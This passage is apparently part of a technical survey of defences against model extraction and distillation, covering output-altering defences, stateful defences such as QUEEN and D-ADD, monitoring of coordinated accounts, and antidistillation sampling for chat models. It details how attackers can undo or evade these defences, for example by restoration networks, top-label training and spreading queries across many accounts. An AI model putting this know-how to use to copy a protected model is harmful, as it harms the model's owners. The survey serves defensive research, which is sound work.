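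GRAD² looks considerably weaker here than in its original tests. It beat MAD in 9 of the 18 cases, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that it won 17 of 18 at the same accuracy budgets. In the distribution-aware attack on CIFAR-10, with five points of accuracy lost, GRAD² raised the clone's error only to 14.1%, compared with 12.9% for random noise and 21.6% for MAD. The original study reported 23.4% for GRAD². On the bird images, random noise beat GRAD² at every budget against both attackers, which fits the idea that noise averages out poorly when there are few images per class.

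Differences in set-up may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-34 for the CIFAR tasks and trained for 100 epochs instead of 50. GRAD² relies on a surrogate that transfers best early in the clone's training, so a longer run could give the clone more time to recover. Each team also ran its rivals' defences itself and found that its own worked best. The disagreement suggests that GRAD²'s advantage depends on training details that an owner cannot control.

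EMMA's results also need a qualification, because these comparisons hold the loss of accuracy constant but not the L1 distance. The matrix that Wu and colleagues describe for the distribution-aware attack on CIFAR-10 has a noise rate of 77%, although it lowers the victim's accuracy by only 2.35 points. At that rate, an answer that put all its probability on one class would be returned with about 23% on that class, an L1 distance of 1.54, which is well above the limit of 1.0. EMMA may therefore suit a service whose customers only want labels, but customers who need probabilities would lose even more than under GRAD².

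Wu and colleagues also compared the learned matrix with a uniform one that had the same noise rate but spread the misplaced probability evenly over the wrong classes. For the knowledge-limited attack on CIFAR-10, the clone's error was 68% with the learned matrix and 29% with the uniform one. The learned matrix lowered the victim's accuracy by about 0.9 points more than the uniform one did, which is far too little to explain the difference. Both matrices apply a fixed rule to every answer, so the protection depends not only on consistency but also on which classes the defender chooses to make the clone confuse.

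The number of queries matters because an attacker may be able to overcome the defence by pooling more answers. Wu and colleagues varied it from 1% to 90% of the query set on the two CIFAR tasks, and EMMA took away more of the clone's accuracy as the number rose. Independent noise should take away less. A matrix learned against a distribution-aware attack also kept considerable strength against a knowledge-limited one, which helps an owner who does not know what queries an attacker will send.

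### Later tests that leave GRAD² out

Some newer comparisons omit GRAD². *D-ADD* (2025) proposes a defence that tracks each account's recent queries. It uses the Knockoff Nets attack to compare this defence with Adaptive Misinformation and two others, but does not test MAD or GRAD².

*Model-Guardian* (2025) tests eight defences that alter answers or raise the cost of querying, including MAD, against seven attacks that generate their own images. Each attack makes up to 20 million queries for CIFAR-10. MAD lowered the victim's accuracy by only 0.38 points but raised the clone's error from 12% to 29% under the DFME attack and from 6% to 30% under DisGUIDE. Both increases are larger than those Mazeika and colleagues measured when MAD added one point to the victim's error.

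So alterations chosen separately for each answer do not always cancel out, even over millions of queries. In these attacks, the victim's answers can also guide which images the attacker generates next, so MAD may make the queries worse as well as the training. Running GRAD² against the same attacks, with both targets, would help show whether a shared direction still adds any protection against them.

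## Whether an attacker can undo a coordinated alteration

Most attackers tested so far train their clones directly on the altered answers, but an attacker who suspects a defence can try to restore the original answers first. A shared alteration follows the same pattern in every answer, so an attacker who works out the pattern once can remove it from all of them. Independent noise has no pattern that would let the attacker remove it from a single answer, although it averages out over many answers and a shared alteration does not.

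### Subtracting a constant

Constant Noising is the easiest defence to undo. Suppose the service adds 0.2 to every answer, and the attacker knows from another source that the true answer to one query is 0.6. The service returns 0.8, so the attacker can work out that the offset is 0.2 and subtract it from every other answer. In the earlier example with two features and 10,000 queries, this reduces the clone's squared error from about 0.04 to 0.0001, the same as with no defence.

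Attackers are more likely to have noisy labels than exact values. Suppose the attacker has *m* inputs with independent labels, each equal to the true value plus noise with mean zero and variance *v*. The average difference between the service's answers and these labels equals the offset plus an error of variance

v/m,

and this error carries over to the overall level of the corrected clone. With *v* = 0.25, a single label is typically off by 0.5, yet 100 labels bring the squared error down to 0.0025. At one cent per label, they cost $1. If the attacker already knows the size of the offset and only needs its sign, 25 labels give the right sign about 98% of the time.

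An attacker can sometimes undo the alteration without any labels. In the simulation with the quadratic function, the true answers run from 0 to 1, and an offset of 0.5 shifts that range to either 0.5 to 1.5 or −0.5 to 0.5. An attacker who knows the true range, and whose queries cover the inputs, can work out the offset by comparing the true range with the range of the answers received.

The theoretical guarantee for Constant Noising does not cover attackers who have a few trusted labels. Wang and colleagues list "side information", such as knowing that the model is monotone or having data from another source, as one of the attacker's resources. But in their proofs they assume the attacker has only queries and answers. Under that assumption, they show that for linear classifiers, a constant shift in the score leaves the clone wrong about as often as the service, whatever learning algorithm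 the attacker uses.

Trusted values also help an attacker against Order Disguise. In the five-query example, the misleading quadratic was off by 1.60 at *x* = 4 and a straight line by 0.08, so an attacker with one trusted value there would know which to keep.

### Correcting a shift in the log-odds

Misleading Shift adds a constant to the log-odds, so the comments stay in the same order when ranked by score. In the earlier example, it lowered the scores of 90 comments from 0.02 to about 0.005 and those of the other 10 from 0.80 to about 0.47. An attacker who knows that about a tenth of the comments are toxic can flag the highest-scoring tenth and recover all the original labels.

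The attacker can also recover the probabilities. If the original scores were well calibrated, their average should match the share of toxic comments, which is about 0.10. The altered scores average 0.05. Only one constant shift brings the average back to 0.10, and it nearly reverses the defender's shift. With more than two classes, the attacker still has only one unknown number to find, because the defender's shift changes the probability of one class relative to the rest and leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged.

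The attacker's estimate of the class balance has to match the comments they send. A collection of offensive posts contains far more toxic comments than Wikipedia discussion pages do, so a figure published for one would mislead an attacker who queries with the other. If 10% of the queries are toxic, labelling a random 100 of them by hand would estimate that share to within about three percentage points.

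In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues test no attacker that makes such a correction. They report the clone's accuracy and F1 score, which both depend on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. A clone could therefore have an F1 score near zero and still rank comments almost as well as the original.

### What the attacker has to know

These corrections work only if the attacker knows the kind of alteration and has outside data it can trust. The more unknown numbers it takes to describe the alteration, the more data the attacker needs. If there are *q* of them and the attacker estimates them by least squares, the squared error of the correction is about *qv*/*m*, compared with *v*/*m* for a single unknown number. Correcting an alteration that varied as freely as the model itself would take about as much outside data as training a model honestly.

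Some kinds of correlated noise are therefore much easier to correct than others. Long-range noise added in order of arrival mostly shifts the clone's overall level, so the attacker can remove most of its advantage over independent noise by estimating one number. In the earlier example, that advantage was a squared error of 0.0025, which the 100 labels above would match. Adding the noise in order of input value creates bumps instead, and the attacker needs trusted labels near each bump to correct them.

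EMMA's mixing matrix lies between these extremes. Each row sums to 1, so a matrix for 10 classes has 90 unknown entries and one for 200 classes has 39,800. But an attacker who knows the matrix can often reverse the alteration exactly. Inverting the three-class matrix shown earlier turns (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) back into (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

Under gradient redirection, the class that gains probability can differ from query to query, so an attacker has no constant to subtract. Even an attacker who knew the budget and the surrogate's ranking of the classes could not always restore the answer. In the four-class example, the defence turned (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02) into (0.62, 0.20, 0.18, 0). This attacker could work out that class 3 had gained 0.10 and that class 2 had not changed. It would also know that classes 1 and 4 had lost 0.10 between them, including all of class 4's original probability, but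 not how much each had lost. Guessing the middle of the possible range would reduce the L1 distance to the true posterior from 0.2 to 0.06.

A real attacker would not have the surrogate, and the defence depends on keeping it secret. A newer method, antidistillation sampling, relies on the same kind of secret. *ADS-C* (2026) describes it as using a hidden proxy student to determine, separately for each query, which change to the answer would do the most harm. GRAD²'s surrogate may be hard to keep secret, though, because the defender trains it on the attacker's own queries, and the attacker could train a similar network on the altered answers.

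### Training on the top label alone

An attacker can avoid much of an alteration by discarding the probabilities and training a clone only on the most probable class in each altered answer. Mazeika and colleagues tested this countermeasure against GRAD² on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the defence was weak, these clones had a higher error than clones trained on the full altered posteriors, but they lost less accuracy as the defence grew stronger. The countermeasure left the attacker worse off in most settings, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GRAD² is robust to it.

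This pattern makes sense because gradient redirection doesn't change the top label of a confident answer unless the budget is large. By using only the top labels, the attacker loses the information in the probabilities, but further alterations do little more to hurt the attack until they start to change labels.

An attacker can also train one clone on the full posteriors and another on the labels alone, test both on a few labelled images and keep the better one. GRAD² then protects the model no better than its altered labels alone would. At small budgets the full posteriors still serve the attacker better, so this countermeasure matters mostly at the large budgets where GRAD² looked strongest.

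All the attackers in this test were knowledge-limited. Mazeika and colleagues did not try the countermeasure with distribution-aware attacks, which they call more effective and more important to defend against. They also did not test an attacker who estimates the alteration and removes it.

### How much uncertainty an altered answer leaves

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who knows the defence well enough to reproduce it, knows the victim model's architecture, and can send unlimited queries. The attacker tries to recover the victim's unaltered output probabilities before training on them.

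The best restoration, measured by squared error, is the average of all the clean posteriors that could have led to the altered one, weighted by how likely each is. Its error depends on how much those candidates differ. Write *Y* for the clean posteriors of *N* queries with *C* classes, *Ŷ* for the altered ones and *Ỹ* for the attacker's restored ones. Tang and colleagues show that

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC/2πe) × exp(2h(Y | Ŷ)/(NC)),

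where *h*(*Y* | *Ŷ*) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain *Y* remains for someone who has seen *Ŷ*. (Strictly, the formula should count *C* − 1 entries per answer, because the last probability follows from the others.) No restoration method can do better than this bound.

Suppose the answer is a single number, and the attacker can infer from the altered version only that the true value lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. The lower bound on the average squared error is then about 0.009. Guessing the midpoint gives an average squared error of about 0.013, so the bound is fairly tight. If the attacker can work out the exact value, the conditional entropy is minus infinity and the bound is zero.

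The entropy covers all the answers jointly, so coordinating the alterations can weaken the bound. If the defence adds the same unknown offset to every answer, an attacker who learns that one number can recover all the clean answers. The bound is then zero, however large the offset. An attacker with no outside data would still be wrong by the full offset, so the defence may work, but the bound does not guarantee it.

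Tang and colleagues therefore propose ModelGuard-S, a defence that destroys information. For each class, the service keeps a list of representative posteriors. When a new answer is within the L1 budget of any representative on its class's list, the service returns the earliest such representative. If none is close enough, it returns the new answer unaltered and adds it to the end of the list. With a budget of 1.0 and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) first on the list, a clean answer of (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) comes back as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), as do many other clean answers. The attacker cannot tell which of them produced the answer it received, even if it knows the whole procedure.

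Returning the earliest match instead of the nearest keeps answers consistent. If the service returned the nearest, its answer to a repeated query would sometimes change as the list grew, and the change would help the attacker locate the clean posterior. Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 queries twice to a service that returned the nearest match. On Caltech-256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two versions of each reduced the mean distance to the clean posteriors from 0.300 to 0.193. Too few answers changed to affect a clone's accuracy much, but the leak could matter more in a larger system.

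### Attacks that restore the answers

An attacker can learn to restore the victim's clean answers without seeing them. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that trains a generative network to turn altered posteriors back into clean ones. The network learns from the attacker's own small shadow models, so the attacker knows both their clean answers and how the defence would alter them. The attacker can learn a rule from shadow models, but not a secret that the defender chose at random, such as the sign of a constant offset.

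The attacker may not need to know the alteration rule in advance. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) combines restoration with a module that uses the pattern of a service's answers to infer which defence it is using. The paper reports that, in tests against four defences, clone accuracy improved by 82.42% in the best case. It also reports promising results against commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++, whose defences the researchers did not know.

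Tang and colleagues compared several such attacks on the same victims. The next table gives the clone's accuracy on Caltech-256. The victim scored 85.7%, and the attacker sent it 50,000 ImageNet images. MAD and both versions of ModelGuard had an L1 budget of 1.0 and kept the top label. In "Averaging", the attacker averages the answers to several slightly transformed copies of each image. "Partial Bayes" approximates the best possible restoration.

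| Defence | No countermeasure | Averaging | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 76.9% | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Top label only | 72.5% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 53.5% | 51.0% | 80.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

MAD lowers the accuracy of a clone by nearly 17 points when the clone is trained on the answers as received. Averaging recovers only about two of those points, so MAD's alterations do not behave like independent noise here. But D-DAE recovers 14 points, and Partial Bayes recovers nearly the whole loss. On the bird task, MAD lowers accuracy by 21 points. D-DAE recovers about half of that, and Partial Bayes again recovers nearly all of it.

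The Partial Bayes results assume an idealised attacker. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues drew the candidate posteriors from near the true clean ones, which a real attacker does not have. Their attacker could also reproduce each defence's alterations, which for MAD presumably means having the defender's surrogate. The D-DAE column is probably closer to what a capable attacker could do today, although a better restoration method might bring attackers closer to the Partial Bayes results.

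Restoration can also make the clone worse. D-DAE did so against ModelGuard-W, and against Adaptive Misinformation it lowered the clone's accuracy on the bird task from 52.1% to 39.1%. Similarly, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) points out that when attackers rewrite a language model's protected text before training on it, they may also remove information that the clone needs.

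Tang and colleagues did not test GRAD², but they did test ModelGuard-W, which solves the same kind of linear programme. ModelGuard-W uses −log *yᵢ* as the value of class *i*, so it moves probability towards the least likely classes. It was the strongest defence in the table against an attacker with no countermeasure, but it lost almost all its protection under Partial Bayes. This suggests that GRAD² may be vulnerable too. However, an attacker can largely infer ModelGuard-W's values from the posterior, whereas GRAD²'s values depend on a hidden network, so the result does not show how much protection GRAD² would lose.

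ModelGuard-S held up much better. Across all the attacks, the best clone reached 75.2% on Caltech-256, 55.6% on the birds, 59.7% on CIFAR-100 and 85.4% on CIFAR-10. When the service returned only labels, the figures were 75.8%, 53.3%, 61.2% and 86.2%. ModelGuard-S protects the model about as well as returning only labels does, but honest users keep some of the information in the probabilities. Tang and colleagues checked this by using the top probability to detect unfamiliar images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scored at least 0.8 with L1 budgets up to 0.75, while labels alone always scored 0.5.

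On CIFAR-10, even with this defence, the best clone was only 2.5 points below the best clone of an undefended model. With ten classes and 50,000 queries, labels alone are enough to train a good clone, so no defence that preserves the top label can weaken the clone much.

### Claims that assume an attacker who does not adapt

Tests against adaptive attackers are still uncommon. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds that researchers have evaluated output-altering defences for language models only against narrow kinds of attacker. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) is more careful than most papers, limiting its claims for its own defence to the attacks and query budgets it tested.

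That caution seems wise because attacks have defeated defences against cryptanalytic extraction, which calculates a network's parameters from its exact numerical outputs. Rounding the outputs failed against an attack that compared them over larger intervals. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) then broke TraintoDefend, which it describes as the only defence researchers still believed effective, with an attack designed around the defence's mechanism.

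For the defences covered so far, these claims depend on the attacker not adapting:

| Claim | What would undermine it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Noising keeps the clone's squared error near *U* | A few trusted labels, or the true range of the answers | Calculation |
| Long-range noise in order of arrival protects much better than independent noise | Enough trusted labels to fix the overall level | Calculation |
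| Misleading Shift makes the clone useless for finding toxic comments | The share of toxic comments among the queries | Calculation |
| MAD greatly lowers the clone's accuracy | A network trained to restore the answers | Experiments on four image tasks |
| GRAD² does more damage as its budget grows | Training on the top label alone | Experiments with knowledge-limited attackers |

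## Defences that remember earlier queries

A stateful defence keeps a record of past use, so it can answer an account's fifty-thousandth query differently from its first, whereas a defence with a fixed rule and no memory treats both the same way. The record may hold only past answers, or it may include a running total of risk or a history for each account.

### Storing past answers

The smallest useful record is a cache, which stores each altered answer and returns it if the same input comes back. This stops an attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating a query, but not by sending similar inputs. If the cache matches only identical inputs, a photograph with one changed pixel counts as new and gets fresh noise.

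*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* proposes a cache that groups similar inputs. The paper deals with services that make a prediction but return only the resulting decision. In one example, a video recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video, then returns the best mix. The attacker sees the mix and wants to copy the hidden prediction model, which is a linear function of the input.

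The same decision is best for a whole range of predictions, so most answers reveal little. The informative queries lie near a boundary, where two decisions are almost equally good. The defence alters answers only there. It treats the list of predicted costs as an arrow and does the following:

1. Find the best decision for the predicted costs.
2. List that decision together with every neighbouring decision that would become best if the arrow turned by an angle of ε or less.
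3. If the list has only one member, return it.
4. If the list has several members and has come up before, return the decision stored for it. Otherwise, pick a member at random, store it and return it.

Suppose decision A is best when the arrow points below 45°, decision B is best when it points above 45°, and ε is 2°. Every query between 43° and 47° produces the same list, A and B. If the random pick is B, all of these queries get B, so the attacker sees a sharp boundary at 43°, and sending more queries only locates this wrong boundary more precisely.

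A cache that looked only for exact matches would make a new random choice for every new input. The attacker would see mixed answers from 43° to 47° and could guess that the true boundary lies in the middle. Storing one decision per list works more like Constant Noising, because it moves the whole boundary one way. It also has the same weakness, because one trusted answer from inside the band can reveal which way the boundary moved.

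Honest users lose little. The paper proves that the average extra cost of the returned decisions, judged by the service's own predictions, is at most the product of ε, the average length of the arrow, and the largest distance between two possible decisions. One of its tests used an ε of 0.0015 radians, less than a tenth of a degree.

The proven protection is also small. The paper gives a lower bound on the error of an attacker whose copy reproduces the altered answers, but only queries near a boundary contribute to it. If the arrows in the example were spread evenly between 0° and 90°, about 4% of queries would fall in the band. These would be 1° from the boundary on average, and half would get the wrong decision, so the bound would be about 0.02°.

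In simulations with five predicted costs and ten input features, 3,000 queries were enough to copy the undefended model almost perfectly under all three of the paper's query strategies. With the defence, the copies were less accurate at 3,000 queries, but their error was still falling as queries increased. The simulations therefore show that the defence slows an attacker, but not that it permanently limits how accurate a copy can become.

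All users share the cache, which needs only one entry for each list of candidates. Two accounts that ask about the same boundary get the same decision, so an attacker gains nothing by comparing their answers.

### A running total of risk

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, propose a defence that keeps a running total for each class to estimate how much an attacker has already learned, which a cache does not measure. They reason that typical examples of a class are more useful for training a clone than unusual ones. In a preliminary test on MNIST, networks trained on typical digits did better than networks trained on outlying ones.

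Before launch, the defender trains a small network that maps each image to a point on a plane, with images of the same class close together. For each class, the defender draws a circle around the centre of the training points, with a radius *d* equal to their average distance from the centre. The defender also trains several shadow models on separate parts of the training data, as stand-ins for the clone.

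QUEEN then handles each query as follows:

1. Find the predicted class and the query's point on the plane.
2. If the point is outside the circle for that class, return a mildly obfuscated answer. The defence moves the image's internal features towards the most distant class, stopping before the top label changes.
3. If the point is inside the circle but within a distance *r* of a recorded point, return the true answer.
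4. If the point is inside the circle and not close to a recorded one, check the running total for the class. Below a threshold *t*, return the true answer, record the point and add to the total. Above it, return a "reversed" answer, designed to push the clone's training backwards.

The paper's introduction describes mild obfuscation as the response to any query below the threshold, but its algorithm applies it only to outlying queries.

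Each recorded point adds

(r²/d²) × s², where s = ½ erfc((distance from centre − d)/d),

to the total. Here erfc is the complementary error function, a smooth curve that falls from 2 to 0. It makes *s* about 0.92 at the centre of the circle and 0.5 at the edge, so typical images count for more. Chen and colleagues used *r* = 0.005 and *t* = 0.2. If *d* were 0.1, about 95 distinct queries at the centre would use up the allowance for a class, compared with 320 at the edge.

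The reversed answer is 2*f* − *y*, where *y* is the true posterior and *f* is the average posterior of some randomly chosen shadow models. If the clone's current posterior is *f*, training on the true answer moves its raw scores in proportion to *y* − *f*. Training on the reversed answer moves them in proportion to *f* − *y*, by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the example from the first section, the true posterior was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the clone gave (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The reversed answer is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which lowers the first score and raises the other two. When the formula gives negative probabilities, the defender uses the valid list of probabilities that comes closest to the same direction.

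QUEEN's reversal is exact only while the clone agrees with the shadow models. Later in training, a reversed answer is merely wrong. QUEEN also computes each reversed answer separately. It uses its memory of earlier queries to determine when to start reversing, but not to make the reversed answers push the clone in a common direction.

Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The next table compares QUEEN with a service that returns only labels. The "best attack" columns give the clone's highest accuracy across all attacks tried, including D-DAE and Partial Bayes.

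| Task | Accuracy the service lost under QUEEN | Clone, no defence | Clone trained on QUEEN's probabilities | Clone trained on QUEEN's top labels | Best attack on QUEEN | Best attack on a labels-only service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 87.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.9 points | 66.7% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| CUB200 | 1.7 points | 80.8% | 0.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
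| Caltech-256 | 3.7 points | 83.6% | 0.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% | 76.0% |

On all four tasks, an attacker who trains on QUEEN's altered probabilities gets a clone exactly as accurate as guessing, which suggests that training failed completely. The attacker would notice this immediately and could switch to training on the top labels, which QUEEN mostly leaves correct. On CIFAR-10, this raises the clone's accuracy from 10% to 81%.

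Against the best attack, QUEEN lowers the clone's accuracy by between 1 and 6 points more than a labels-only service does. On the bird images, the clone loses 6.3 points of accuracy and the service loses 1.7. On CIFAR-10, the clone loses only 1.0 point and the service loses 2.7. Unlike a labels-only service, QUEEN gives honest users probabilities as well as labels, but the paper does not report how far the altered probabilities are from the true ones.

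It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the running total. When Chen and colleagues varied the threshold on CIFAR-10, the service reversed no more than about a tenth of its answers. The mild obfuscation of outlying queries, which needs no memory, may therefore do much of the work. Raising the threshold made both the service and a D-DAE clone more accurate, so the reversed answers do have some effect. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round for the clone, but a caption in the published version of *QUEEN* (2025) confirms that a higher threshold weakens the defence.)

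Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for choosing *t* and *r*, meant to guarantee that the clone stays inaccurate. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a model's error on a sample is likely to be from its true error. Giving fewer honest answers loosens this limit, but a loose limit does not prove that the clone is inaccurate, so the formula can help a defender choose settings but does not guarantee protection.

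The average loss of accuracy may hide large differences between customers. A customer who submits unusual images gets obfuscated probabilities from the first query. An animal shelter that uploads hundreds of distinct, ordinary photographs of cats could use up the allowance for cats and start to receive reversed answers, although it is not copying the model.

### A history for each account

QUEEN measures how much of a class a user's queries have covered. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether a user's recent queries, taken together, look like those of an honest customer. Its detector is called ADD, and the full defence built on it is called D-ADD.

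The method uses an image's features, which are the numbers that the service's own network computes just before it chooses a class. It works like this:

1. Before launch, calculate the mean and covariance of the features for each class in the training data. The covariance describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together.
2. For each account, store the features of its latest *N* queries. Mei and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-100 and 64 for their other tasks.
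3. When a query arrives, group the stored queries by predicted class and calculate the same statistics for each group.
4. Measure the distance between each group and the training data for its class. Average these distances, giving each class a weight equal to its share of the account's queries.
5. If this score exceeds a threshold, return a random label. Otherwise return the true answer.

For a class with training mean μ and covariance Σ, and account mean *m* and covariance *S*, the distance is

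‖μ − m‖² + tr[Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½],

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the training images of cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. An honest customer whose cats have a mean of 5.5 and the same spread has a distance of 0.25. An attacker whose supposed cats are really pictures of other things, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, has a distance of 5.

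Looking at several queries together makes detection much more reliable. Mei and colleagues compared ADD with a detector that judges each query separately by the model's confidence, setting each threshold so that 95% of honest queries passed. In an attack on a CIFAR-10 model using CIFAR-100 images, 34% of the images passed the confidence test, but none passed ADD with a window of only eight queries. In the harder case, an attack on a CIFAR-100 model using CIFAR-10 images, 60% passed the confidence test and 11% passed ADD with a window of 256.

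An earlier account-level detector, PRADA, did far worse on the first of these tests and let about 96% of the attack through. It measures the distances between an account's queries and checks whether they follow a normal distribution. *D-ADD*, an extended version of the work, explains that this check suits attacks that mix real images with artificial variations. But Knockoff Nets can draw all its images from one natural source, so the distances between them look ordinary.

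Independent label noise averages out only if the true label is more common than the others. D-ADD gives a flagged account labels unrelated to its images, so there is no signal to recover. A defender could not do this to every user, but the account history lets it do so only to suspects.

The next table gives the results against Knockoff Nets:

| Task | Service, no defence | Service with D-ADD | Clone, no defence | Clone under Adaptive Misinformation | Clone under D-ADD |
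|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 83.5% | 12.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 86.1% | 48.7% | 27.5% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 77.2% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 5.2% |
| Flowers-17 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 27.2% | 5.9% |

Discarding the probabilities and using only the labels helps an attacker against QUEEN, but not against D-ADD. DFMS, an attack that generates its own images and needs only labels, produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 89.0% accuracy when there was no defence and 10.9% under D-ADD. D-ADD also adds little overhead. A window of 64 queries takes about 64 kilobytes, so one gigabyte holds the histories of about 16,000 accounts, and the defence adds less than five milliseconds per query.

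Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes honest queries generally resemble the training data more than attack queries do, and that the network's features capture the difference. They tested an attacker who has some images from the same source as the training data and mixes them evenly among the others. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 such images making up a tenth of the queries, the clone reached 25.9%, compared with 89.3% without the defence.

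However, a clone trained on those 5,000 images alone reached 70.8%. Mei and colleagues count this as a success for D-ADD, because the other 90% of the queries only made the attacker's clone worse. An owner might be less satisfied, since an attacker who sends only matching images can still get a fairly good clone. Mei and colleagues did not test D-ADD against anything like the distribution-aware attacker of Mazeika and colleagues, who had far more matching images.

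The assumption can also fail for honest users. The table gives the service's accuracy on test images from the same source as the training data, but real customers use different cameras or care about only a few classes. Mei and colleagues simulated this for the CIFAR-10 model by taking the honest queries from STL-10, another collection of photographs. With a window of 16, a threshold that passed 95% of these queries also passed about 1% of the attack's. For handwritten digits, when honest users sent only three of the ten digits, and from a different collection, about 14% of the attack's queries passed. A threshold that passes 95% of honest queries would also give honest users a random label for one query in twenty. The extended version therefore corrects an account's features for a general shift before scoring them.

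The number of past queries a defence considers is a compromise. A longer history gives more reliable statistics and better separates honest accounts from attackers. With a shorter one, the defence reacts faster when an account's behaviour changes, and an attacker needs more ordinary-looking queries to disguise each attack query. An honest customer who sends a batch of odd images also stays under suspicion for less time, because newer queries replace them sooner.

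### Queries spread over many accounts

A record kept for each account describes an attacker well only if the attacker uses one account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. Its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

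That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. A per-account query limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would probably also stop many paying users.

Splitting queries across accounts affects the two account-based defences differently. If QUEEN keeps a separate total for each account, every new account starts at zero. An attacker with 100 accounts can then get about 100 times as many true answers to sensitive queries before any total reaches the threshold. The only countermeasure Chen and colleagues suggest is checking IP addresses, which they do not test.

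D-ADD should resist splitting queries across accounts better, because it depends on the kind of images an account sends rather than the number. An account with 670 queries would fill a window of 64 ten times, and on CIFAR-10 a window of eight was enough to separate attackers from honest users. Splitting would help an attacker mainly if each account sent only a handful of queries, or if the images looked like those an honest user would send. Mei and colleagues did not test split queries either. Their method also needs a fixed set of classes, so it could not protect a general chat model like Claude without major changes.

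If a popular image service pooled the records of all accounts into one QUEEN total, honest customers would soon use up the allowance for each class, and everyone would start to receive reversed answers. The cache of decisions avoids this because it does not try to identify attackers. A defence that punishes suspicious behaviour must first work out which accounts belong together.

A service can look for accounts that share payment details, devices or network addresses. In the preprint *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asks what the service can still learn from the queries if the accounts share none of these. Khilar's monitor looks each week for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way, compared with groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks.

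The study added simulated campaigns to logs of real chatbot conversations. On 17 later weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor detected simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined each account separately detected almost nothing in the development data.

Honest users also act together. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company may send the same template from several accounts. A copying campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most coordinated honest group. Honest teams running a standard test of the model's abilities from several accounts set off the alarm in 79–80% of the development weeks, about as often as real copying did.

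Khilar also found no setting of the method fit for deployment when colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total. The successful tests used 50 colluding accounts in groups of at most a few hundred, or 14–50% of the total. If all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report had been active in the same week, they would have made up 2.5% or less of a service with at least 960,000 active accounts.

These false alarms limit what a service can safely do with a flagged group. If it responded as D-ADD does, a customer comparing models before buying one would receive random answers and conclude that the model was bad. A person would need to review the accounts before the service altered any answers, and the attacker could keep collecting true answers during the review.

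## Language models: altered text and linked samples across accounts

A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the service draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different answer each time. Commercial services return the text, usually with few or none of the probabilities.

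An attacker distils such a model, the teacher, by training a student model on prompts paired with the teacher's answers. Each token in an answer acts like a hard label drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs many tokens to learn what one full list of probabilities would give it.

Although an attacker cannot average two essays, they can draw several answers to one prompt and keep the useful ones, an option that a classifier's probabilities do not give. Suppose a defence leaves the teacher with a 70% chance of solving a maths problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is 91% after two attempts and 97% after three. The attacker must be able to recognise a good answer, which is easy for maths problems with published solutions and code that comes with tests, but much harder for essays.

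### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities from which the service draws each token. It favours tokens that are likely under the teacher model and would also harm a student model trained on them.

To estimate the harm, the defender uses a proxy student, which plays the same role as the surrogate network in gradient redirection. Let *g* be the gradient of the proxy's loss on some task, such as solving maths problems. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training on a token *v* moves the student's parameters along ∇ log p(v), where p(v) is the probability the student gives to *v* after the text so far. The harm from *v* is therefore roughly

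Δ(v) = ⟨g, ∇ log p(v)⟩.

This is the same quantity as the value cᵢ in gradient redirection, with *g* as the target instead of the all-ones list. The defender does not have to compute a separate gradient for each token. It can move the proxy's parameters a small distance ε along *g* and see how much the log-probability of each token changes:

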